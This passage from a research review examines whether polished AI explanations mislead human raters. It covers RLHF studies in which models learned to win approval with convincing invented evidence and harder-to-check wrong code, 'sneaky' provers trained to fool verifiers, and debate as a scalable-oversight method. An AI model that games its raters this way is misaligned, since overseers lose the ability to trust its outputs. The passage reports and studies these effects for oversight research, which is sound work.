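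The researchers conclude that evaluators relied more on such surface cues as the tasks became denser. This is plausible, since dense answers take more work to check, but the study can't establish it because the questions and the rating form both changed each round. The questions were first about real events, then everyday problems, then things that don't exist. The last round also had the fewest questions and the simplest form, so it was less demanding in some ways. The three evaluators were members of the research team, so it is notable that they missed so many errors, but three people are too few to measure a trend.

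### Copying the style of a better model

A model can learn a style that raters like without learning the knowledge that usually goes with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models to copy ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

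On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies were no more accurate than the models they started from, and sometimes less. In one example, a copy answered a technical question with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

The 70% includes ties, and the tests used different questions from the comparison, so the results don't directly show how often raters accepted a wrong answer. Ratings also partly reflected ability, since they rose when the researchers started with a larger and more capable model. But a developer who relied only on the ratings would have concluded that the small models had nearly caught up.

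Imitation can transfer ability when the examples contain what the model needs to learn. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 factual questions and answers like those in the test, its accuracy rose sharply.

Replacing the crowd workers with AI judges would not obviously help, since GPT-4's ratings of the copies followed the same trends as people's. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, found that AI judges' preferences did not track more concrete measures of what developers want from a model.

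### More approval, but not more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on this problem, compared models before and after training on three kinds of reward. Two of the rewards were for answering two-choice questions about long stories. One came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other from a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbots. The third reward was for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

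The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers about the stories, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, at ten minutes per program. Correctness barely improved after training, but approval rose.

| | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stories, specific reward** | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Stories, general reward** | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
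| **Programming** | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specific reward, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not simply become careless.

The figures also suggest that people became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept them. Approval counts right and wrong outputs that people accepted. Mistaken verdicts count wrong outputs they accepted and right ones they rejected. Adding the two gives all the right outputs plus twice the wrong outputs accepted. If correctness did not change at all, then

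rise in wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in mistaken verdicts)/2

as a share of all outputs. For programming this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.4 points, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. People accepted no more of the right programs than before. A change in acceptance bias alone would have increased acceptance of right programs too, so discrimination must have fallen.

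It's less clear that polish caused this. After training, the model's arguments about the stories contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence. But its wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate parts, so people had to rely on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. Training on approval reinforces whatever raters accept, whether it's clear writing or code that is hard to follow.

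### A flaw in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems with it in a 2026 conference blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the stories, so they couldn't check answers against them. The model in training received only the beginning of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question.

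Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text explains much of the difference between the two experiments.

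Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters often can't check everything either. That fairly describes some rating work, but their paper didn't mention the missing text, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people, so it doesn't challenge the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular trained models. But it undermines the idea that ordinary preference training would have a similar effect. In terms of the tank example, the reward models for the stories had almost no way to reward correctness, so a was close to 0 and only persuasiveness was left to reward. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about questions that raters can't check than about questions they can.

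### Taking style out of the ranking

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula behind the ranking. For length alone, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β(A) − β(B) + γ × z)

where β is the strength of each model, γ is the effect of length, and z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 words against one of 20 gives a z of 0.33, while 520 words against 500 gives only 0.02. The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes, and the ranking then uses β. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

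Length had by far the largest effect of the four. When style was controlled for, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Some small models seem to have gained votes by writing like larger ones, much as the copies of ChatGPT did.

A regression of this kind can remove the average advantage only of features that someone has counted, so it misses polish that nobody has measured. The two wrong rationales about the tank have no headings, bold text or lists, and the polished one is five words shorter. If users preferred the polished one, the regression would give a higher strength estimate to the model that wrote it.

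Measuring polish might not be enough either. The regression can separate the effect of a model from the effect of answer length only because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If a model's writing were always equally polished, researchers could not tell from the votes whether people liked the polish or something else about the model.

Controlling for length can also discount real improvements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that showing its working may make an answer both longer and better. The regression may then attribute part of the improvement to length alone. They suggest randomised trials as a remedy. Even with perfect style control, the ranking would still reflect users' other preferences, including for wrong answers they didn't recognise as wrong. Adjusting the ranking also doesn't change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still rewards length.

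In 2025, Arena added controls for emojis and emotional tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, Arena also began correcting some of its votes for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

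Arena has since introduced rankings that depend less on votes. Its June 2026 ranking of AI agents takes into account user behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent produces, and an index from October tracks failures such as false attribution. Downloads still reflect approval, since people also download files that contain mistakes. Checking for false attribution comes closer to measuring whether the work is correct.

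### Training a model to be checkable

Developers should still train models to write clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

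The researchers then trained the model, which they called the prover, against a much smaller verifier that estimated whether a solution was right. The prover received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with right solutions when its role was "helpful", and with wrong ones when its role was "sneaky". After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, so it learned to reject the tricks that had fooled it.

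Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as those of the original, less accurate model. People took no part in the training, so writing that helped a small AI system check solutions evidently helped them too.

The sneaky prover also improved, and people caught fewer of its mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A greater readiness to accept solutions can't easily explain the whole pattern. It would also make people better at judging right solutions and worse at judging wrong ones, but people had trouble judging the model trained only for correctness even though more of its answers were right.

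Unlike in ordinary preference training, the verifier learned from solutions whose correctness the researchers knew. When they dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover learned in early rounds to score highly with answers that were right less than 20% of the time. Retraining the verifier made this harder, but there was no clear evidence that people found the solutions easier to judge. Clarity therefore seems to help when the reward also depends on correctness, but the method needs problems with known answers.

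The model trained to write checkable solutions got about 60% of the problems right, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax", and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of problems right, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time because the rewriting model almost always kept the solver's answer. A single model trained for both purposes got only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. The rewritten solutions were shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. Because these solutions were written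 after the solver had answered, they also don't necessarily show how it reached its answer.

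## Does debate between models protect the judge from polish?

Training a model against a verifier, as Kirchner and colleagues did, requires problems with known answers. Debate is meant to work without known answers. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other while a human judge decides who wins. A debater that writes a fluent falsehood should lose if its opponent can show the judge what is wrong with it. Debate therefore works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

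In the usual experiment, one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge knows less than either. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. Most of the oversight judgements in earlier sections were of this kind.

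Consultancy is harsher than everyday use, though, because the researchers order the consultant to defend wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, and that a fairer comparison would let the consultant choose its answer. None of the human experiments below that compare debate with consultancy gave the consultant that choice.

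### One question, argued twice

Many of these experiments use questions about long science-fiction stories that the debaters have read but the judge may not have. A judge who hasn't read the story has to choose between two fluent accounts of it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters were people, mostly from a university debating team, and the stories averaged 27,700 characters. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The software highlighted these quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they came from the story, and listed them in story order. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

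One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans. Debater A defended the right answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans. Debater B argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A quoted a later passage in which the arrested Cubans complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. The judge favored B at 70% and asked A to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov. A quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat, and the judge switched to favoring A at 60%. In the third round, A quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then favored A at 99%, noting that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B had not contested it.

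The judge could check that each quotation was genuine, where it appeared in the story and whether it supported the claim beside it, but could not check the debaters' plot summaries or see what neither had quoted. However, B had read the story and had good reason to object to a false summary, so B's failure to object was also evidence that the summary was accurate.

Another judge got the same question in a consultancy, where a consultant argued only for B's answer. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called the scapegoat theory a tough sell, but did not say that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After eleven turns, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant might be hiding something.

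Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts because it shows the contrast well, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the mechanism operates. The pair also shows that a lone adviser can mislead without polished writing. The consultant's writing was chatty and full of typos, and the judge went wrong because of what the consultant left out. Polish would presumably make such an omission harder to notice.

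### When arguments added nothing

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for each of two answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers. Sixteen judges could consult the story and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They always saw the short extracts the writers chose as evidence, but only sometimes saw the arguments.

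With the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. They abstained in the remaining cases. The differences were not significant, and they nearly disappeared when the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain. Poor writing probably doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help, since those the researchers graded averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality.

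The prose around the extracts added nothing, but debate may still be useful. Even the judges who saw no arguments had evidence selected by each side, which is one of debate's main products, and the earlier experiment found that extracts improved accuracy.

### When debate beat consultancy

Michael and colleagues kept the story from the judges altogether. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. Judges also needed fewer rounds in debates, an average of 2.7 compared with 4.0 in consultancies. However, the consultancies started months after the debates, with a different mix of people. Once the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

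A judge who gave probability *p* to the right answer scored log₂(*p*), minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty, giving the right answer 99% scores −0.01, 50% scores −1, and 40% scores −1.32. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by stopping at once and declaring 50%.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). The model often repeated the same quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its poor arguments for wrong answers made them easy to recognize as wrong.

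Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by selecting their arguments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one an AI model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions of the same kind. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, with the same overall word limit for both formats. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

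Thirteen of the 16 judges who gave feedback said they relied mostly on quotations. This fits the earlier finding about extracts and suggests that much of the protection comes from evidence a polished writer cannot invent.

### Why persuasion helps in one format and misleads in the other

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, measured by how often a judge chose their answer. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Most of this evidence comes from an AI judge, and the test on people was smaller. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker models than with GPT-4-Turbo, but the questions were different. Results with people were also very similar for the two weaker models, although AI judges had rated one far more persuasive, so people and AI judges evidently don't find the same things persuasive.

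The scores from the tank example help explain how this can happen. There, a correct rationale gained *a* points and a polished one gained *b*. If both debaters are equally polished, the chance that the judge picks the right one is

sigmoid((a + b) − b) = sigmoid(a)

so polish cancels out, however much the judge likes it. In a consultancy the judge has one text and must decide whether it is convincing enough. Nothing cancels, and more polish makes the judge readier to accept right and wrong answers alike.

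Even when the effect of polish cancels out, a judge who can't see any difference in correctness can only guess, because *a* is zero. A good opponent helps by raising *a*. Against the polished wrong rationale about the tank, it could point out that the loss was a fifth of 100 litres and the gain only a fifth of 80, so the judge knows which two numbers to compare. Raising *a* from 1 to 3 would raise the judge's accuracy from 73% to 95%.

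The calculation also assumes that the debaters write equally well. If only the wrong side were polished, it could still win. The polished wrong rationale beat the halting correct one more often than not. Using two copies of the same model makes a mismatch less likely, but one answer may still be easier to defend well.

Skill should raise *a* if the debater with the right answer has better evidence to find. The mistakes in the experiment by Khan and colleagues support this. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilful model would choose bad quotations less often, but would be better at hiding evidence.

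Style can still sway judges in a debate. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of each wrong verdict and blamed rhetoric and style in 8% of cases in both formats, which is only two of about 25 wrong verdicts in each. This count probably misses some cases, since a judge swayed by good writing may sincerely give another reason.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike Pashkov, COVID-19 is a subject many people already have views on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about the disease in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, who judged claims before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. The models argued from reference sources and cited them.

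Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate had a clear advantage among people with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 71% after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics improved in both formats, with no significant difference between the two.

The consultancy results show how much power a lone adviser had. The table gives the share of judges who ended with the right answer.

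| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultant right** | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| **Consultant wrong** | 49.3% | 18.9% |

When human judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half gave up the right answer. Overall, judges accepted about 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 0.67 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and a c of −0.66, which indicates a strong bias towards agreeing.

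Debate might have helped just by removing that leaning, since a judge can't agree with both sides. But a judge with the same d′ and no leaning would have been right only about 63% of the time. Debate reached 70%, so it probably also helped people tell true claims from false ones. (The judges in debates did start about two points higher.)

The seven-point gain is much smaller than the gains with hidden stories. A judge who knows nothing about a story has more to learn from a good quotation than a judge who has been reading about COVID-19 for years. The result is still useful, because people who oversee AI systems usually bring opinions to the task.

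### When there is nothing to quote

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They warn that without it, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent an alternative story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether debate protects judges from being swayed by fluent writing. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, with no tool for verifying quotations. In one debate, a debater cited Concorde's passenger service as proof that a market for supersonic flight existed when the United States restricted it. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Both wrote fluently, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde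 would have had little basis for choosing between them.

Each participant read a single exchange and gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after it.

| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate (92 people)** | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| **Consultancy (80 people)** | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The debate group improved significantly, but it started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

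Two other groups in the study also read debates and judged them before discussing them with anyone. With those groups included, the accuracy of all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 changing from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. This larger sample is better evidence that debate helps even without quotations. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, at about 10 points with a confidence interval from −2 to 22. The interval is wide because so few people took part in consultancies.

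In consultancy, people read a fluent account of an unfamiliar subject with nobody pointing out its flaws. Consultancy raised their confidence the most but did not make their answers more accurate.

### What AI judges can and can't tell us

Researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge because it is cheap, but its verdicts are not direct evidence of how people would judge. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the AI judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse. They were also overconfident, whereas the human judges were underconfident in debates.

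In one of their tests, an AI judge was most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could add their own prose, and least accurate when they had only prose. Prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. No experiment with people has shown this directly, though the null result from 2022 is consistent with it.

Debate does not reliably help AI judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did about 6% better when the two models worked through their disagreement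 together instead of debating, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

Training can also change what debaters write. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to beat an opponent with models trained to persuade a judge alone. In the final test, both kinds wrote one argument for each side, so the judge saw the same format. The judge was more accurate when reading arguments from the models trained for debate. Facing an opponent in training apparently led them to write arguments that were more useful to the judge, even when nobody could reply. But training on an AI judge's verdicts has the same weakness as training on raters' approval. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

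### When the judge can't follow the objection

An opponent may find the error and still fail to make the judge understand it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong. Those debates were short and concerned short stories. In a dispute over one step of a proof, a judge who lacks the mathematics may read both the objection and the reply easily without being able to tell which is right. Such debates need a separate test of whether the judge followed the exchange.

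An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* distinguishes judges who use a criticism to check the answer themselves from those who treat it as testimony. A judge who hears the objection about the tank can do the sum, but one who hears that step 14 of a proof misuses a theorem may learn only that the two models disagree. Michael and colleagues hoped that judges who couldn't check a criticism would at least report that they were unsure.

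None of the human experiments tested errors of this depth. They used stories, health claims and facts about technology, where a single piece of evidence can often settle the question. They do show how well a judge's confidence indicates which verdicts are right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence in non-interactive debates with verified quotations, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Carro and colleagues, whose debates had no quotations, had to raise the cut-off to 85%, which left 28% of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

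## How can a rater's comprehension be checked separately from reading ease?

Researchers who want to know whether people understand an explanation often just ask them. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 12 people read two explanations of a program's decisions and answered "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine answered with a plain yes. The researchers took this as evidence that people could comprehend the explanations. But readers' opinions of their own understanding predict their test scores only weakly.

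A comprehension check gives raters a task that they should be able to do only if they have understood the explanation. There are at least five kinds of check, and raters can pass any of them without understanding if it is badly designed.

### Asking what follows

An inference question asks about something that an explanation implies but doesn't state. For the polished wrong rationale, the question could be "According to this explanation, how much water would a 100-litre tank hold after losing and regaining 20% twice?" The answer is 100 litres. A rater who answers correctly has understood that, according to the explanation, the changes cancel every time, and has applied this to a new case.

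The real amount is about 92 litres, so a rater who ignored the wrong explanation and did the sum would give a different answer from one who followed it. This makes wrong explanations convenient for testing comprehension. After the correct explanation, the answer is 92 litres whether the rater followed the text or never read it.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to pass without reading. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes four questions to check whether participants understood an explanation of how language models work. One is a true-or-false question about whether the models need a lot of data to learn. Another is about how they select the next word, with "Choose the least probable" as one option. Someone who follows the news could do well on these questions without seeing the explanation.

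The remedy is to try the questions on people who haven't read it. If a share *g* of them answer correctly, and a share *s* of readers do, then a rough estimate of the share who learned the answer from the text is

k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

If 70% of readers and 25% of non-readers answer a question correctly, k (the readers' score adjusted for correct answers given without reading) is 60%. If 40% of non-readers answer correctly, k falls to 50%. A question that nearly all non-readers answer correctly should be removed.

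Researchers can also hide the conclusion and ask raters to supply it. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), people judged how much one member of an online community trusted another. They answered each of 12 questions twice, first unaided and then with a language model's reasoning. The researchers had removed the final answer from that reasoning to encourage careful reading. Asking twice gives a baseline for each question, though people may repeat their earlier answer. In the tank example, the rater would read that the gain matches the loss and would have to say how much water is left.

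### Planting an error

Another check is to put a mistake into an explanation and see whether the rater finds it. The method comes from research on children. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) gave elementary school pupils essays that contradicted themselves. Even 12-year-olds judged many of them comprehensible. The children could remember the conflicting statements, were capable of the logic needed to see the conflict, and weren't generally reluctant to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that they didn't spontaneously compare the statements.

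Adults miss planted errors too. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, Baker and Anderson (1981) changed single words in history passages, so that all industries were privately owned in one sentence and the textile industry was government owned in the next. They later showed 90 college students the paragraphs again, told them that some contained an inconsistency, and asked which sentence it was in. About a third of the answers were wrong. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) reports three experiments in which adults judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it, and still overlooked at least 40% of the inconsistencies. One missed error is therefore weak evidence that a rater reads badly, and a useful test needs several planted errors.

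Whether a planted error tests comprehension depends on its type. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* distinguishes falsehoods, which conflict with facts a reader may know, from contradictions, which conflict with another part of the text. In the correct tank rationale, a researcher could change "20% of those 80 litres" to "20% of those 70 litres", but a rater could find this contradiction by matching numbers, without understanding the problem. A better planted error would be "It then gains 20% of the original 100 litres, which is 20, so it ends with 100 litres." The arithmetic is right and the sentences agree with each other, but in the question the tank gains 20% of what is left. To catch this error, the rater has to know what the second percentage refers to.

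Raters can also flag every error by objecting to everything. *The Contributions of Language Skills and Comprehension Monitoring to Chinese Reading Comprehension* describes a test that guards against this. Children judged whether nine short stories made sense, and three of them did. In one of the other six, a girl wears blue every day but likes to have everything purple. The children got a point for each correct judgement and another for correctly explaining what was wrong with each faulty story. A child who called every story nonsense and explained nothing would have scored 6 out of 15.

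False alarms are sometimes reasonable. When Baker and Anderson repeated the task with 36 other students and asked for written explanations, only 29% correctly reported that the unaltered passages had no inconsistency. Many of the others said a passage conflicted with their beliefs about history. An AI explanation that researchers consider error-free may also contain a mistake, so someone should read raters' objections before counting them as false alarms.

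A reader's failure to report an error is harder to interpret than an objection. In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, Winograd and Johnston (1980) had sixth graders read stories with an absurd sentence in the middle, such as a sentence about a broken dinner dish in a story about visiting the circus. Among the good readers, 56% pointed out every error, compared with 18% of the poor readers. Winograd and Johnston list twelve reasons why a reader might not report an error, including trust in the writer, reluctance to criticise the experimenter, and an inference that makes the odd sentence fit. For example, some children apparently assumed that a teacher in one story was at Sunday school, which made the planted sentence sensible.

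Reading time is a poor substitute for a direct test of comprehension, though it would be easier to use. In Baker and Anderson's study, students spent longer on sentences that contradicted the rest of the passage, but those who slowed down were no more likely to identify the contradictory sentence afterwards.

### Predicting the next answer

A rater who has understood how a model solves one problem should be able to predict its answer to a similar one. After the wrong tank rationale, the question could be: "A shop raises a price by 10% and then cuts it by 10%. What final price will this model's answer give?" The rationale implies that the price returns to its starting point, so a rater who understood it should predict that answer, even though the correct price is 1% lower.

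A rater's prediction can be wrong because the rater misunderstood the explanation or because the explanation is unfaithful. Researchers should therefore compare the prediction with both what the explanation implies and what the model answers. If the explanation implies "the same price" and the rater predicts that, but the model answers "1% lower", the rater correctly understood an unfaithful explanation.

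The easiest way for a rater to cheat is to ignore the explanation and predict that the model will answer every new problem correctly. If the model is right on 90% of them, the rater scores 90%. The test therefore needs some problems on which the explanation implies that the model will make a mistake, and some on which it doesn't, so that always predicting a mistake fails too.

### Restating the argument later

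For this check, the rater judges a few other explanations, then writes down the argument about the tank from memory. As with delayed summaries, the exact wording will have faded by then. Griffin and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which people summarised texts either immediately or after a delay. Both groups reported judging their understanding by how much they could recall, but recall was a better guide to comprehension after the delay.

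A rater who restates the flawed rationale as "The gain matches the loss, so they cancel" would earn little credit, because that repeats it almost word for word. A rater who writes "It treats both 20 per cents as the same amount of water" would earn full credit, and has probably also noticed the mistake. A good restatement of the correct rationale would be that the tank loses a fifth of a full tank but gets back only a fifth of what is left.

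A good restatement is strong evidence of comprehension if the rater had no notes. A bad one is weaker evidence of poor comprehension, because the rater may have understood the argument and then forgotten it. Raters usually have the explanation in front of them when they give a verdict, so they don't need to remember it for long.

### Finding the step that matters

The rater can also identify the step the conclusion depends on. In the wrong rationale, that step is "the gain matches the loss", because the changes cancel only if the two amounts of water are equal. In the correct rationale, it is that the tank gains 20% of 80 litres, not of 100.

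This task is about the argument rather than the model, which was the subject of Levy and colleagues' task, so raters can find the answer in the text.

Polished writing marks important steps with words such as "because" and "so". A rater could therefore choose the clause after "because" without understanding it. Guessing is harder when the rater is asked what would happen if the step were false. For example, if the tank gained 20% of the original 100 litres, it would end up full. A rater who can explain that understands how the step affects the result.

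Of the five checks, this one comes closest to testing what a rater needs to reach a verdict, because a rater who knows which step the argument depends on also knows where to look for a mistake.

### Nine questions about a reasoning trace

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used several of these ideas to test whether diagrams make reasoning traces easier to understand. Eighteen people each read three traces by DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text, one as a set of expandable blocks and one as a timeline. They answered nine questions about each trace.

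| Question | How the researchers used the answer |
|---|---|
| What was the model's main strategy? | Two researchers who didn't know which display the person had seen scored it from 0 to 2 |
| At which step did the model become confident in its answer? | Compared with the correct step |
| Did the model check its work? | Compared with a list of the checks in the trace |
| If so, how? | Compared with the same list |
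| What percentage of the reasoning went on checking? | Distance from the true percentage |
| Were any steps unnecessary? | Counted how many people reported some |
| Is the final answer correct? | Marked right or wrong |
| How confident are you in that judgement? | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| How logically sound was the reasoning? | Rating from 1 to 5 |

Participants also rated how easy each display was to use, which let the researchers compare ease with comprehension. The timeline had the highest median ease rating, at 6 out of 7, followed by the blocks at 5 and the raw text at 4. But only 8 people using the timeline found the step where the model became confident, compared with 11 using the raw text and 13 using the blocks. The numbers are small, but they show that the display people find easiest is not necessarily the one they understand best.

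The difference in comprehension between displays was not visible in people's verdicts on the final answer either. The median score for describing the model's strategy was 1 with the raw text and 1.5 with either diagram, but with each display, 16 or 17 of the 18 people judged the final answer correctly. The problems were easy to check without the trace; for example, one asked how many clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

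One of the largest differences is the least informative about comprehension. People using the diagrams estimated the share of checking with a median error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for those using raw text, but the diagrams displayed the percentage, so people only had to copy it. Most of the other comprehension questions are about how the trace is organised, and a person could answer them well without knowing whether the argument works. A test for oversight would benefit from a planted error or a question about the step that matters.

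### Crossing polish with correctness

To measure how polish affects raters, an experiment has to vary it separately from correctness, as the four tank rationales do. It also has to record reading ease, comprehension and verdicts as separate results.

Suppose a research team chooses 16 problems and writes four explanations for each: right and plain, right and polished, wrong and plain, and wrong and polished. The plain versions should still be competently written, because halting prose would make the difference in fluency larger than the one developers usually face. The plain and polished versions of an explanation make the same claims in the same order, with the same length, stated confidence, warmth, citations and layout.

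One hundred raters judge all 16 problems. Each rater sees only one explanation per problem and four of each kind, and the team rotates the versions so that 25 raters see each one. For every explanation, the rater does three things in this order:

1. accepts or rejects the answer
2. rates how easy the explanation was to read, from 1 to 7
3. answers two inference questions, with the explanation still on the screen

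The figures below are invented. The last two columns show two possible results for polished wording. The comprehension scores include the correction for people who could have answered without reading.

| | Plain | Polished: mostly persuades | Polished: helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Felt ease** | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| **Comprehension** | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| **Right answers accepted** | 80% | 88% | 86% |
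| **Wrong answers accepted** | 40% | 58% | 32% |
| **d′** | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
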